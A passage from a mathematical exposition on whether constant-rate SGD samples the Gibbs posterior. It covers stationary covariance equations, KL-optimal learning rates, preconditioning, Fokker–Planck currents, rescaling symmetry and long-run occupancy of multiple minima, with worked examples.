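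$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

The equation is easiest to read when $A$ and $C$ share eigenvectors. Each shared direction then has a curvature $a_i$ and a noise variance $c_i$, and the weights vary along it with variance

$$s_i = \frac{\eta\,c_i}{2B\,a_i}.$$

A larger learning rate or a smaller minibatch widens the cloud without changing its shape. Momentum, which carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous step, also widens it, multiplying every variance by $1/(1-m)$.

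Part of this argument was heuristic when it appeared. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (Negrea, Yang and colleagues, 2022) later proved a rigorous version. If the learning rate is fixed within a run but shrinks as $n$ grows, the path of SGD converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The theorem doesn't require the model to be correct. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) proves a sharp Gaussian approximation to the stationary distribution for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and curvature bounded away from zero. This result assumes bounded noise that doesn't depend on the weights.

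### When the two distributions coincide

For a quadratic loss, the Gibbs posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{n\beta}{2}w^\top A w)$, a Gaussian with covariance $(n\beta A)^{-1}$. Mandt and his co-authors take $\beta=1$ and include the prior in the loss. Along a direction with curvature $a_i$, the posterior variance is $1/(n\beta a_i)$. SGD's variance also falls as $1/a_i$, but with an extra factor $c_i$.

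Substituting $\Sigma=(n\beta A)^{-1}$ into the stationary equation turns the left-hand side into $2I/(n\beta)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two distributions therefore coincide only if

$$C = \frac{2B}{n\beta\eta}\,I .$$

SGD's stationary distribution matches the Gibbs posterior only if the gradient noise is isotropic, whatever the curvature. Adjusting the inverse temperature $\beta$, the learning rate $\eta$ or the batch size $B$ can give the two distributions the same overall spread, but their shapes will still differ if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

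### The best single learning rate

Since an exact match is usually out of reach, Mandt and his co-authors choose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior. For SGD's distribution $q$ and the posterior $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from $q$, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. For these two Gaussians at $\beta=1$,

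$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\Big[n\,\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma)-\log\det(nA\Sigma)-d\Big].$$

Taking the trace of the stationary equation gives $\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma)=\frac{\eta}{2B}\mathrm{tr}\,C$, and because $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\eta$, the determinant contributes $d\log\eta$. Apart from constants, the divergence is

$$\frac{\eta\,n}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C-\frac{d}{2}\log\eta ,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

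$$\eta^* = \frac{2Bd}{n\,\mathrm{tr}\,C}.$$

At the learning rate $\eta^*$, SGD's average rise in loss above the minimum, $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma)$, equals $d/(2n)$, the same as under the posterior. Weights from such a run would therefore give $d/2$ in the LLC estimator of the previous section, the correct value for a regular model, however badly the shape of their distribution matched the posterior's. This makes agreement on average loss poor evidence for the local claim.

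The divergence that remains measures the error in shape. When $A$ and $C$ share eigenvectors, it equals

$$\frac{d}{2}\,\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } c_i}{\text{geometric mean of the } c_i}.$$

The mismatch depends only on the number of weights and how unequal the noise is across directions, not on the curvature. For a given degree of inequality, it grows in proportion to the number of weights.

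### An example with two weights

Take $A=C=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, with $n=1{,}000$ examples and minibatches of $B=10$. The trace of $C$ is 101, so $\eta^*=40/101{,}000$, or about 0.0004.

| | Flat direction | Steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 100 |
| Gradient noise variance | 1 | 100 |
| Posterior variance | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| SGD variance at $\eta^*$ | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| SGD variance divided by posterior variance | 0.02 | 2 |
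| Share of the average rise in loss, posterior | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the average rise in loss, SGD | 1% | 99% |

Even at the best learning rate, SGD's variance is about 50 times smaller than the posterior's along the flat direction and twice as large along the steep one. The posterior is a long, thin ellipse, while SGD's distribution is circular. The divergence between the two is 1.6.

The errors are lopsided because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ heavily penalises SGD's distribution for extending where the posterior has almost no density, but only lightly for being too narrow. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, penalises excess narrowness more than excess width. Mandt and his co-authors show that when $A$ and $\Sigma$ commute its minimum is at $\eta=\frac{2B}{nd}\mathrm{tr}(C^{-1})$, which is about 0.01 here. No single learning rate matches the posterior's variance in both directions.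 At 0.01, SGD's variance would be half the posterior's along the flat direction and, by the continuous-time formula, 50 times the posterior's along the steep one.

The run also has to last long enough to reach its stationary distribution. In a direction of curvature $a$, the influence of the starting point fades over roughly $1/(\eta a)$ steps. At $\eta^*$ this is about 25 steps in the steep direction and about 2,500 steps (25 passes through the data) in the flat one. With much smaller curvatures, it can take longer than any realistic training run. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) calculates that the variance along nearly flat directions grows roughly in proportion to time, while the variance along steep directions levels off.

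### Why the noise tends to follow the curvature

Setting $C$ equal to $A$ in the example may look arbitrary, but it is what statistical theory predicts for a correct model. Suppose the loss is $-\log p(z\mid w)$ for data $z$, and the data really come from the model with some setting of the weights. Probabilities integrate to one, so the first and second derivatives of $\int p(z\mid w)\,dz$ with respect to $w$ are both zero. Now

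$$\nabla^2\log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - \nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top .$$

Averaged over data from the model, the first term on the right becomes $\int\nabla^2 p\,dz=0$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla^2\log p\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top\big].$$

The left-hand side is the Hessian of the loss. The right-hand side is the gradient noise covariance, because the average gradient is zero at the true weights. Statisticians call both the Fisher information. When small changes to the weights in some direction strongly affect the predictions, both the curvature of the loss and the gradient noise are large in that direction.

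When $C=A$, the stationary equation has the solution $\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{2B}I$, so SGD's density depends only on the distance from the minimum. In the example, moving a given distance from the minimum along the steep direction raises the loss 100 times as much as moving the same distance along the flat one, but SGD's density is the same at both points. SGD is therefore a poor sampler of the statistical model's posterior in the case that suits the model best.

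In linear regression with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and half the squared error as the loss, $C=\sigma^2A$ at the true weights, so SGD's iterates again have the same variance in every direction. An earlier theorem, restated in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023), supports this without treating the noise as constant. For single-example steps starting at the minimum, the variance in any direction is at most $\eta\sigma^2/(1-\eta R^2)$, where $R^2$ bounds the size of the inputs.

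When the model is wrong, $C$ and $A$ can have different shapes. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) sets out this general case, in which statisticians describe the uncertainty of the fitted weights by the "sandwich" $A^{-1}CA^{-1}$ instead of $A^{-1}$. A wrong model could have isotropic noise by chance, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

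### Preconditioning and averaging

One remedy is to use different step sizes in different directions. A preconditioner is a matrix $H$ that multiplies the gradient in place of the single learning rate. The stationary equation becomes

$$HA\Sigma+\Sigma AH=\frac1B\,HCH .$$

With $H=\frac{2B}{n}C^{-1}$, both sides equal $\frac{4B}{n^2}C^{-1}$ when $\Sigma=(nA)^{-1}$. Under the assumptions, SGD then samples from the exact posterior. In the example, the preconditioner sets the step size to 0.02 along the flat direction and 0.0002 along the steep one, which gives the required variances of 0.001 and 0.00001.

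A full preconditioner has $d^2$ entries, which is a trillion for a network with a million weights. A diagonal one has one step size per weight, and Mandt and his co-authors propose $2B/(nC_{kk})$ for weight $k$. They also analyse the weaker correction used by the optimiser AdaGrad, which divides the step size by the square root of $C_{kk}$. With its best overall learning rate, this correction makes the variance in the example 5.5 times too small along the flat direction and 1.8 times too large along the steep one, which reduces the ratio between the two errors from 100 to 10.

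Averaging successive weights also changes the shape of the distribution. Over a long window of $T$ steps, the average has covariance close to $A^{-1}CA^{-1}/(TB)$. When $C=A$ and the window covers one pass through the data, so that $TB=n$, this expression equals the posterior covariance. Mandt et al. concluded that averaging can produce one true posterior sample per pass. Negrea et al. call this conclusion wrong because it drops terms that are not small when the window is only one pass long.

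The two-weight example shows the size of those terms. According to the full formula, the average's variance is the posterior's multiplied by

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x},\qquad x=\frac{\eta n a}{B}.$$

At $\eta=0.01$, half the learning rate at which SGD starts to diverge, the factor is 0.99 in the steep direction and 0.37 in the flat one. Mandt and his co-authors tested averaging on synthetic regression data whose inputs had the same variance in every direction, so the curvatures were nearly equal and this difficulty hardly arose.

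### The experiments on regression

To test the theory, Mandt and his co-authors ran constant-rate SGD on three datasets. They used linear regression for wine quality (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression for detecting skin in images (245,057 examples, 3 features). All three losses included a quadratic penalty. Minibatches had 100 examples for the wine and protein data and 10,000 for the skin data. The following KL divergences compare a Gaussian fitted to the visited weights with a Gaussian approximation of the posterior.

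| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1,000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD, largest stable constant step | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

The theory described SGD itself well, since the covariance of the weights it visited agreed closely with the stationary equation. The distribution of those weights resembled the posterior much less closely until the full preconditioner corrected its shape. Plain SGD did better on the wine and skin datasets than black-box variational inference, a standard way of fitting a simple distribution to a posterior, but that method is a weak baseline on these data.

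The paper describes its figures only as divergences "between" the two distributions, but given the size of the protein figure, they are probably reverse divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. At $\eta^*$, a value of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ near 1,000 would mean that the product of SGD's variances was smaller than the posterior's by a factor of about $e^{2000}$. The reverse divergence reaches 1,000 if the variance in a single direction is about 2,000 times too small. The large figures probably arise because SGD's variance is too small along flat directions. In the two-weight example, the reverse divergence at $\eta^*$ is 23, compared with 1.6 for $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

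The diagonal preconditioner also gave an odd result on the skin dataset, where the measured divergence was nearly twice that of a single learning rate. A single learning rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner, so the best diagonal preconditioner cannot do worse. Either the diagonal formula misses the optimum or one of the assumptions fails on this dataset. Mandt and his co-authors attribute the full preconditioner's remaining error on the wine dataset to finite steps, since a small dataset has a broad posterior and SGD needs a large learning rate to match it.

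SGLD's errors have an explanation in the same theory. Its injected noise adds $2I/(n\beta)$ to the right-hand side of the stationary equation. Because the equation is linear, the covariance of SGLD without the pull towards $w^*$ is the sum of two familiar pieces,

$$\Sigma_{\text{SGLD}}=(n\beta A)^{-1}+\Sigma_{\text{SGD}} .$$

Constant-step SGLD therefore overestimates the posterior covariance by exactly the covariance of plain SGD at the same effective learning rate. In the two-weight example at $\eta^*$, the variance is 2% too large in the flat direction and three times too large in the steep one.

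Another experiment used softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, on MNIST and a forest cover dataset. It tested whether SGD could choose the strength of regularisation, not whether its samples matched a posterior. None of the paper's models was a deep network, and every posterior comparison used a loss with a single minimum. Negrea and colleagues later tested their theory at larger scale, on logistic regression with a million observations and a deliberately misspecified Poisson regression with 150,000, but those models are also far simpler than neural networks.

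### A temperature for SGD

Researchers often summarise the connection between SGD and the posterior with one number, a temperature. Smith and Le derive a "noise scale" of $\eta(n/B-1)$, which is about $\eta n/B$ for small minibatches. They state that the temperature is proportional to this noise scale if the gradient covariance is constant and proportional to the identity, a condition that later summaries can easily omit. They acknowledge that minibatch noise is not isotropic and changes with the weights.

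Under their condition, with $C=cI$, the matching formula above gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{\eta n}{B}\cdot\frac{c}{2},$$

which also supplies the constant of proportionality. If the noise differs between directions, each direction has its own temperature, with $c_i$ in place of $c$. In the two-weight example, the noise scale at $\eta^*$ is about 0.04, and the temperatures are 0.02 along the flat direction and 2 along the steep one. The posterior has a temperature of 1 in both.

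Smith and Le tested the noise scale on a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained on MNIST images. The minibatch size that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the number of training examples once there were about 20,000. It also grew with momentum $m$ as $1/(1-m)$. These results are good evidence that $\eta n/\big(B(1-m)\big)$ controls the strength of the noise. But this factor multiplies the whole covariance matrix, so the same scaling could appear with strongly anisotropic noise. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the noise is isotropic, as it must be for the factor to act as a temperature.

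### The effect of finite steps

In one dimension the continuous-time approximation is unnecessary. A step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2c/B$, so the stationary variance $s$ satisfies

$$s=(1-\eta a)^2s+\frac{\eta^2c}{B},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{\eta\,c}{B\,a\,(2-\eta a)} .$$

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that the distribution of the weights converges to a Gaussian with exactly this variance when the noise is Gaussian and $0<\eta a<2$. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives the same step-by-step balance along each eigenvector of the Hessian. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) had already treated discrete steps on a quadratic loss in any number of dimensions.

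The exact variance is the continuous-time value multiplied by $1/(1-\eta a/2)$, the same widening that Cai found in SGLD. This factor is 2 at $\eta a=1$ and grows without limit as $\eta a$ approaches 2. At $\eta^*$ in the example, it increases the variance by only 2%, even in the steep direction. At the learning rate near 0.01 that minimises the reverse divergence, it doubles SGD's variance in the steep direction, making it about 100 times too large instead of 50.

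With several weights the exact equation has one more term:

$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A-\eta A\Sigma A=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman show that its solution agrees with the continuous-time one to leading order in $\eta/B$. If $C=A$, the exact solution is $\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{B}(2I-\eta A)^{-1}$, which is widest in the steepest directions, where the posterior is narrowest. A large learning rate therefore worsens the mismatch in shape. The error can be even worse when the noise grows with distance from the minimum. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* identifies learning rates at which the usual continuous-time equation predicts a finite variance but the variance of real SGD grows exponentially.

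### Checking the local claim

A researcher can check most of the theory's conditions for a particular run. They can compare the loss at visited weights with its quadratic approximation, and estimate $C$ at several of those weights to see whether it changes. They can also confirm that the learning rate times the largest curvature is well below 2, and that the run has lasted many times $1/(\eta a)$ steps, where $a$ is the curvature in the flattest direction. If these checks succeed, the stationary equation predicts the covariance of the weights late in SGD training from $A$ and $C$.

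We also have to measure the noise variance along different directions before we can call that distribution a Gibbs posterior. If the variance is about the same in every direction, the local claim holds with $\beta=2B/(n\eta c)$; otherwise it holds only for SGD with a suitable preconditioner. Neither result bears on the endpoint claim or the stage claim.

The Gaussian pull in the local posterior can also force an exact match with the distribution of SGD weights, but in the natural case, $C=A$ with unequal curvatures, this requires removing the loss from the posterior. With the pull, the posterior covariance is $(n\beta A+\gamma I)^{-1}$. In this case, it equals SGD's covariance $\frac{\eta}{2B}I$ only when $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=2B/\eta$.

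## Theory when gradient noise varies and there are several minima

At a quadratic minimum, SGD samples the Gibbs posterior only if the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction. This result also assumes that the noise is constant and that the run stays in one basin. Both assumptions can fail for a neural network, because the noise changes as the weights move and the loss can have many minima. SGD may still have a stationary density, and any such density can be written as $e^{-\Phi/T}$, but the effective potential $\Phi$ depends on the noise as well as the loss.

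### The Fokker–Planck equation

Count time in units of $1/\eta$ steps, so that the continuous version of SGD drifts with velocity $-\nabla L$, and let $D(w)=\eta C(w)/(2B)$ be its diffusion matrix. If a very large number of runs have density $p(w,t)$, the Fokker–Planck equation describes how that density changes:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot J,\qquad J=-p\,\nabla L-\nabla\cdot(Dp).$$

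The probability current $J$ is the net flow of runs past each point. Its first term carries runs downhill, and its second moves them away from places where runs are dense or the noise is strong. The density is stationary when every neighbourhood gains as much probability as it loses, or $\nabla\cdot J=0$. If the noise is constant and isotropic, with $D=TI$, then for $p\propto e^{-L/T}$ the second term is $-T\nabla p=p\nabla L$, which cancels the first, so the current is zero everywhere. The stationary distribution is therefore the Gibbs posterior with $T=1/(n\beta)$, as long as $L$ includes any weight decay used as the prior. This holds for any loss that grows fast enough at large distances, quadratic or not. The two terms generally don't cancel for other noise. In one dimension, the only exceptions are diffusions of the form $D=T+k\,e^{L/T}$, and there is no reason to expect the noise to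 grow exponentially with the loss.

### Noise that grows away from the minimum

Regression with a single weight shows what happens when the noise grows with distance from the minimum. Let the inputs $x$ be standard Gaussian, let the labels $y$ be pure noise with variance 2, and let the model predict $wx$. The loss is half the squared error, so $L(w)=w^2/2$ plus a constant. The gradient on one example is $x^2w-xy$, and its variance is $2(1+w^2)$. The constant part of the variance comes from the labels, and the part that grows with $w$ comes from differences between inputs. With $T=\eta/B$, the diffusion is $D=T(1+w^2)$.

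A stationary current on a line has nowhere to circulate, so it must be zero:

$$w\,p+\frac{d}{dw}\Big[T(1+w^2)\,p\Big]=0 .$$

With $q=(1+w^2)p$ this becomes $q'/q=-w/\big(T(1+w^2)\big)$, which integrates to $q\propto(1+w^2)^{-1/(2T)}$. Hence

$$p(w)\propto(1+w^2)^{-\left(1+\frac{1}{2T}\right)} .$$

This is a power law, where the Gibbs formula predicts the Gaussian $e^{-w^2/(2T)}$. At $T=0.1$ the two compare as follows.

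| Distance from the minimum | SGD density, relative to its peak | Gibbs density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.000064 | 0.000000002 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | $3\times10^{-20}$ |

Close to the minimum the two distributions are nearly the same, with SGD's variance, $T/(1-T)$, 11% larger than the Gibbs value of $T$. So the local claim can be a fair approximation for the weights that SGD usually visits and still fail completely for rare excursions, which matter when there is another basin to escape to.

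The continuous-time formula gives an infinite variance for $T\geq1$, but the variance of real SGD diverges at a smaller $T$. With one example per step, the exact variance is $\eta/(1-\tfrac32\eta)$, which diverges as the learning rate $\eta$ approaches 2/3.

From $p\propto e^{-\Phi/T}$, the effective potential in this example is

$$\Phi(w)=\left(\tfrac12+T\right)\log(1+w^2).$$

The potential $\Phi$ contains $T$, so changing the learning rate changes both the potential and the temperature. As the learning rate goes to zero, $\Phi$ approaches $\tfrac12\log(1+w^2)$ rather than the loss. At $w=3$ this limit is 1.15, while the loss has risen by 4.5. A small learning rate keeps the weights where the two functions agree, but the functions still give different heights for a barrier farther out.

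If the noise is stronger on one side of the minimum than on the other, the most probable weight moves too, toward the quieter side, to the point where $L'+D'=0$. With $D=T\big(1+(w-1)^2\big)$ and $T=0.1$, the density peaks at $w=0.17$, although the loss is lowest at $w=0$.

### Noise that vanishes at the minimum

If every label is zero, $w=0$ fits all the examples perfectly. Each example's gradient is $x^2w$, which vanishes at the minimum, and the diffusion is $D=Tw^2$. The zero-current equation gives $p\propto|w|^{-(2+1/T)}$, which rises so steeply near zero that its integral is infinite, so no stationary density exists. The stationary distribution puts all its probability on the point $w=0$.

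The discrete steps show the same thing directly. With one example per step,

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta x_t^2)\,w_t ,$$

so each step multiplies the weight by a random factor. At small learning rates these factors shrink it towards zero, and at zero it stays. The loss is still $w^2/2$, however, so the Gibbs posterior is still a Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta)$. Only an infinite $\beta$ would match SGD.

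As a function of the loss, the density that failed to integrate is $L^{-(1+1/(2T))}$. Ziyin and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, mention earlier work that found such power laws by assuming that the noise covariance depends only on the loss value. In this example, such a power law could describe a stationary distribution only if the loss had a positive minimum.

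Deep linear networks behave similarly. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to reproduce a target matrix and tracked each of its singular directions separately. They assumed that the layers stay balanced in size and aligned with those directions, which reduces the dynamics to one equation per direction. With label noise, the stationary distribution for each direction is approximately a Boltzmann (Gibbs) distribution, which collapses to a point when the label noise is removed. Their experiments agreed qualitatively with this theory even without the two assumptions, and noise that varied with the weights described the end of training better than constant isotropic noise did.

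Their theory draws fresh examples at every step, so no noisy label is repeated for the network to memorise. With a fixed training set, a large enough network can fit the noisy labels too, and the gradient noise then vanishes again. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, distinguish this case from training that redraws the label noise at each step. Redrawn noise keeps the gradients random even where the training loss on the clean labels is zero, and the weights can drift slowly among solutions that fit those labels perfectly. In certain models the drift leads towards flatter or sparser solutions, but Huang and Deng caution against treating that as a general law.

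### Circulating currents

In two or more dimensions a stationary current can flow in closed loops. Constant noise and a quadratic loss are enough to produce one. For the Gaussian stationary density with covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient is $\nabla p=-\Sigma^{-1}w\,p$, so the current is

$$J=(D-A\Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1}w\,p .$$

The current vanishes only if $D=A\Sigma$. Since $D$ is symmetric, $A\Sigma$ must then be symmetric, so $A$ commutes with $\Sigma$ and therefore with $D$. Conversely, if $A$ and $D$ commute, $\Sigma=A^{-1}D$ solves the stationary equation and the current is zero. Since $D$ is proportional to the gradient noise covariance $C$, the current vanishes exactly when $C$ commutes with the Hessian $A$, that is, when the two share an eigenbasis.

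For an example where they don't, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=T\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stationary equation $A\Sigma+\Sigma A=2D$ gives $\Sigma_{ij}=2D_{ij}/(a_i+a_j)$, so

$$\Sigma=T\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gibbs posterior at temperature $T$ has variances $T$ and $T/3$. SGD has the same variances and therefore the same average loss, so a researcher who checked only those numbers would find a perfect match. But SGD's two weights have a correlation of 0.43, while under the posterior they are independent. There is also a net flow, with velocity

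$$\frac{J}{p}=\frac1{13}\begin{pmatrix}-3w_1+12w_2\\-4w_1+3w_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation is clockwise along the ellipses of constant density and takes about 13 time units, or $13/\eta$ steps, per turn. A single run shows no visible orbit, because the noise removes most of the influence of the weights' earlier position within a few time units. The rotation appears only in averages over many movements.

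Such a process violates detailed balance, the condition that movements from any region to another are as frequent as movements back. Langevin dynamics with exact gradients and isotropic noise satisfies this condition, so its stationary motion looks statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, unlike SGD's motion in this example. Because the density stays constant, detecting the current requires knowing the order in which SGD visits regions, not just how often it visits each one. The posterior doesn't describe that order.

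Huang and Deng expect currents to be common in deep learning because the noise is anisotropic and depends on the weights. They cite arguments that the circulation helps SGD explore wide valleys. Measurements are needed to determine whether this circulation occurs in real networks.

### The effective potential

The Gibbs posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises the free energy

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]-T\,H(q),$$

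where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $q$ is. Variational inference works by minimising such a quantity. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, prove that SGD also minimises a free energy, but with $\Phi$ in place of $L$. In their words, SGD performs variational inference "for a different loss than the one used to compute the gradients".

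The core of the argument is short. Let $p_\infty$ be the stationary density and define $\Phi=-T\log p_\infty$. For any distribution $q$,

$$T\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\infty)=\mathbb{E}_q[\Phi]-T\,H(q).$$

The next position of the weights depends only on their present position and fresh randomness. For any such process, the KL divergence to the stationary distribution never increases, so the free energy on the right never increases during training.

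This is true of any such process with a stationary density, so on its own it says little about SGD. It can't predict where SGD will go either, because computing $\Phi$ this way requires knowing the stationary distribution already. The result is useful for showing what goes wrong when someone puts the loss in place of $\Phi$. Inserting $p=e^{-\Phi/T}$ into the definition of the current and rearranging gives

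$$\nabla L=\frac1T\,D\,\nabla\Phi-\nabla\cdot D-\frac{J}{p}.$$

Anisotropic noise enters through $D\nabla\Phi/T$, noise that varies with position through $\nabla\cdot D$, and circulation through $J/p$. When $D=TI$ the current is zero and $\nabla L=\nabla\Phi$, so the potential is the loss. In the two-weight example, where only the variation with position is missing,

$$\Phi=\frac{8w_1^2-12w_1w_2+24w_2^2}{13},\qquad L=\frac{w_1^2+3w_2^2}{2}.$$

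The equation also implies that the loss gradient can be non-zero where $\Phi$ is flat. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that gradient noise in deep networks is far from isotropic. They report gradient covariances whose rank is as low as 1% of their dimension, and conclude that the most likely trajectories do not resemble Brownian motion around critical points, where the loss gradient is zero.

### Rescaling symmetry and the law of balance

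The symmetries of a network can also separate SGD from the posterior, and here there is an exact calculation. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight $v$ and then by a weight $u$. The loss depends only on the product $uv$, which gives it the same rescaling symmetry as a network with rectified linear units. If $g$ is the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product, the gradients are $vg$ for $u$ and $ug$ for $v$. After one step the new weights are $u'=u-\eta vg$ and $v'=v-\eta ug$. Squaring and subtracting, the cross terms cancel:

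$$u'^2-v'^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

The difference between the squares shrinks at every step, provided $g$ is not zero and $\eta|g|$ is below $\sqrt2$. In continuous gradient descent without noise, the difference stays constant. Near a minimum the average of $g$ is zero, but the noise keeps $g^2$ positive, so SGD continues to equalise the weights. With $\eta=0.1$ and a typical $g^2$ of 1, the imbalance halves about every 69 steps.

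Ziyin and colleagues call the general result the law of balance. Under this law, SGD converges to a lower-dimensional subset of weight space when the loss has a rescaling symmetry. In the two-weight network, this subset is $u^2=v^2$.

The Gibbs posterior does not favour balanced weights in this way. Suppose the loss is lowest along the valley $uv=1$ and the prior is $e^{-\gamma(u^2+v^2)/2}$ with $\gamma=0.01$. The loss is constant along the valley, so only the prior limits the spread there. The density, measured on a logarithmic scale of $u/v$, stays within a factor $e$ of its peak until one weight is about 200 times the other. Increasing $\beta$ narrows the posterior across the valley but not along it, so no choice of temperature reproduces the balance. If the gradient noise vanishes because the network fits every example, SGD stops equalising the weights and they keep any remaining imbalance.

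Ziyin and colleagues also found the stationary distribution of a minimal linear model that has both a width and a depth. The two-weight network is simple enough to solve here. Let the inputs be $\pm1$ and the labels $mx$ plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with $m>0$, and write $\theta=\eta\sigma^2/B$. Once the weights are balanced with $u=v>0$, each drifts with velocity $u(m-u^2)$ and has diffusion $\theta u^2/2$. Setting the current to zero gives

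$$p(u)\propto u^{\,2m/\theta-2}\;e^{-u^2/\theta}.$$

The average of the product $uv$ under this density is $m-\theta/2$, which is below the best value. The density is integrable near zero only if $\theta<2m$. If the learning rate or the label noise is large enough to violate this condition, SGD drives both weights to zero and the network ignores its input, even though zero is not a minimum of the loss. The Gibbs posterior doesn't collapse this way at any temperature.

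The noise in this solution also vanishes at $u=0$, so in continuous time a run that starts with positive weights never reaches the equally good solution where both are negative. The posterior gives the two solutions the same probability. Huang and Deng report that exact solutions for diagonal linear networks, a family that includes this one, show such phase transitions and also regions that runs cannot move between.

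### Several minima and the cost of moving between them

With several basins, the endpoint claim concerns the long-run share of time SGD spends in each. The continuous-time equation is not a reliable way to calculate these shares. As the learning rate shrinks, it tracks SGD accurately over a fixed span of time, but the time needed to reach stationarity grows exponentially, so small errors can become significant. In *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (2024), Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues instead analyze the discrete steps using large deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events fall.

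The probability that SGD follows a given path $\gamma(t)$ is roughly $e^{-S/\eta}$, where $S$ is the action, or cost, of the path. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction,

$$S=\int\frac{\lVert\dot\gamma+\nabla L(\gamma)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the minibatch gradient, so it includes the effect of the batch size. Moving downhill along the gradient, $\dot\gamma=-\nabla L$, costs nothing. For the cost of a climb, expand the square:

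$$\lVert\dot\gamma+\nabla L\rVert^2=\lVert\dot\gamma-\nabla L\rVert^2+4\,\dot\gamma\cdot\nabla L .$$

The last product is the rate at which the loss rises along the path, so a path that climbs a height $\Delta L$ has an action of at least $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$. Gradient descent in reverse attains this bound, so it is the path of least action.

Azizian and colleagues compute such a cost for moving between every pair of critical regions, meaning connected sets of minima, saddle points or maxima. The energy $E_i$ of a region combines these costs. Draw one arrow out of every other region so that all the routes eventually lead to region $i$, add up the costs of the arrows, and choose the cheapest such drawing. A region has low energy if it is easy to reach from everywhere else. They prove that for small learning rates the long-run share of time near region $i$ is, to leading order,

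$$\mu_i\propto e^{-E_i/\eta}.$$

This distribution has the Gibbs form, with the learning rate as the temperature. SGD also spends exponentially more time near minima than near saddles or maxima, and exponentially little time away from critical points.

Under constant isotropic Gaussian noise, $E_i=2L_i/\sigma^2$ up to a constant, where $L_i$ is the loss in region $i$. This is the ordinary Gibbs ranking with $T=\eta\sigma^2/2$. If the noise is isotropic but its variance depends on the loss, the energy is $2\int dL/\sigma^2(L)$. When the variance grows linearly with the loss, this integral is a logarithm, as in the regression example. In both cases a lower loss means a lower energy, so the minimum with the lowest loss still ranks first. The order can change only if the noise differs between basins at the same loss.

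The theorem assumes that the loss grows at large distances and that the noise has light tails, though some researchers dispute that the noise in real networks is light-tailed. It also requires the noise to have positive variance in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise doesn't meet this requirement when there are more weights than examples, or when the network fits every example. Azizian and colleagues cite Wojtowytsch, who showed that when the noise vanishes on a whole manifold of global minima, the stationary distribution of the continuous-time process concentrates on that manifold.

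### A case in which SGD favours the worse minimum

Suppose a loss function of one weight has two minima of equal curvature with a barrier between them, and the gradient noise is stronger in the deeper basin. The noise changes strength at the top of the barrier, where the slope is almost zero, so the change itself has little effect on how hard it is to cross the barrier from either side.

| | Deeper minimum | Shallower minimum |
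|---|---|---|
| Loss at the minimum | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss at the barrier | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient noise variance $\sigma^2$ | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of leaving, $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$ | 0.5 | 1.6 |
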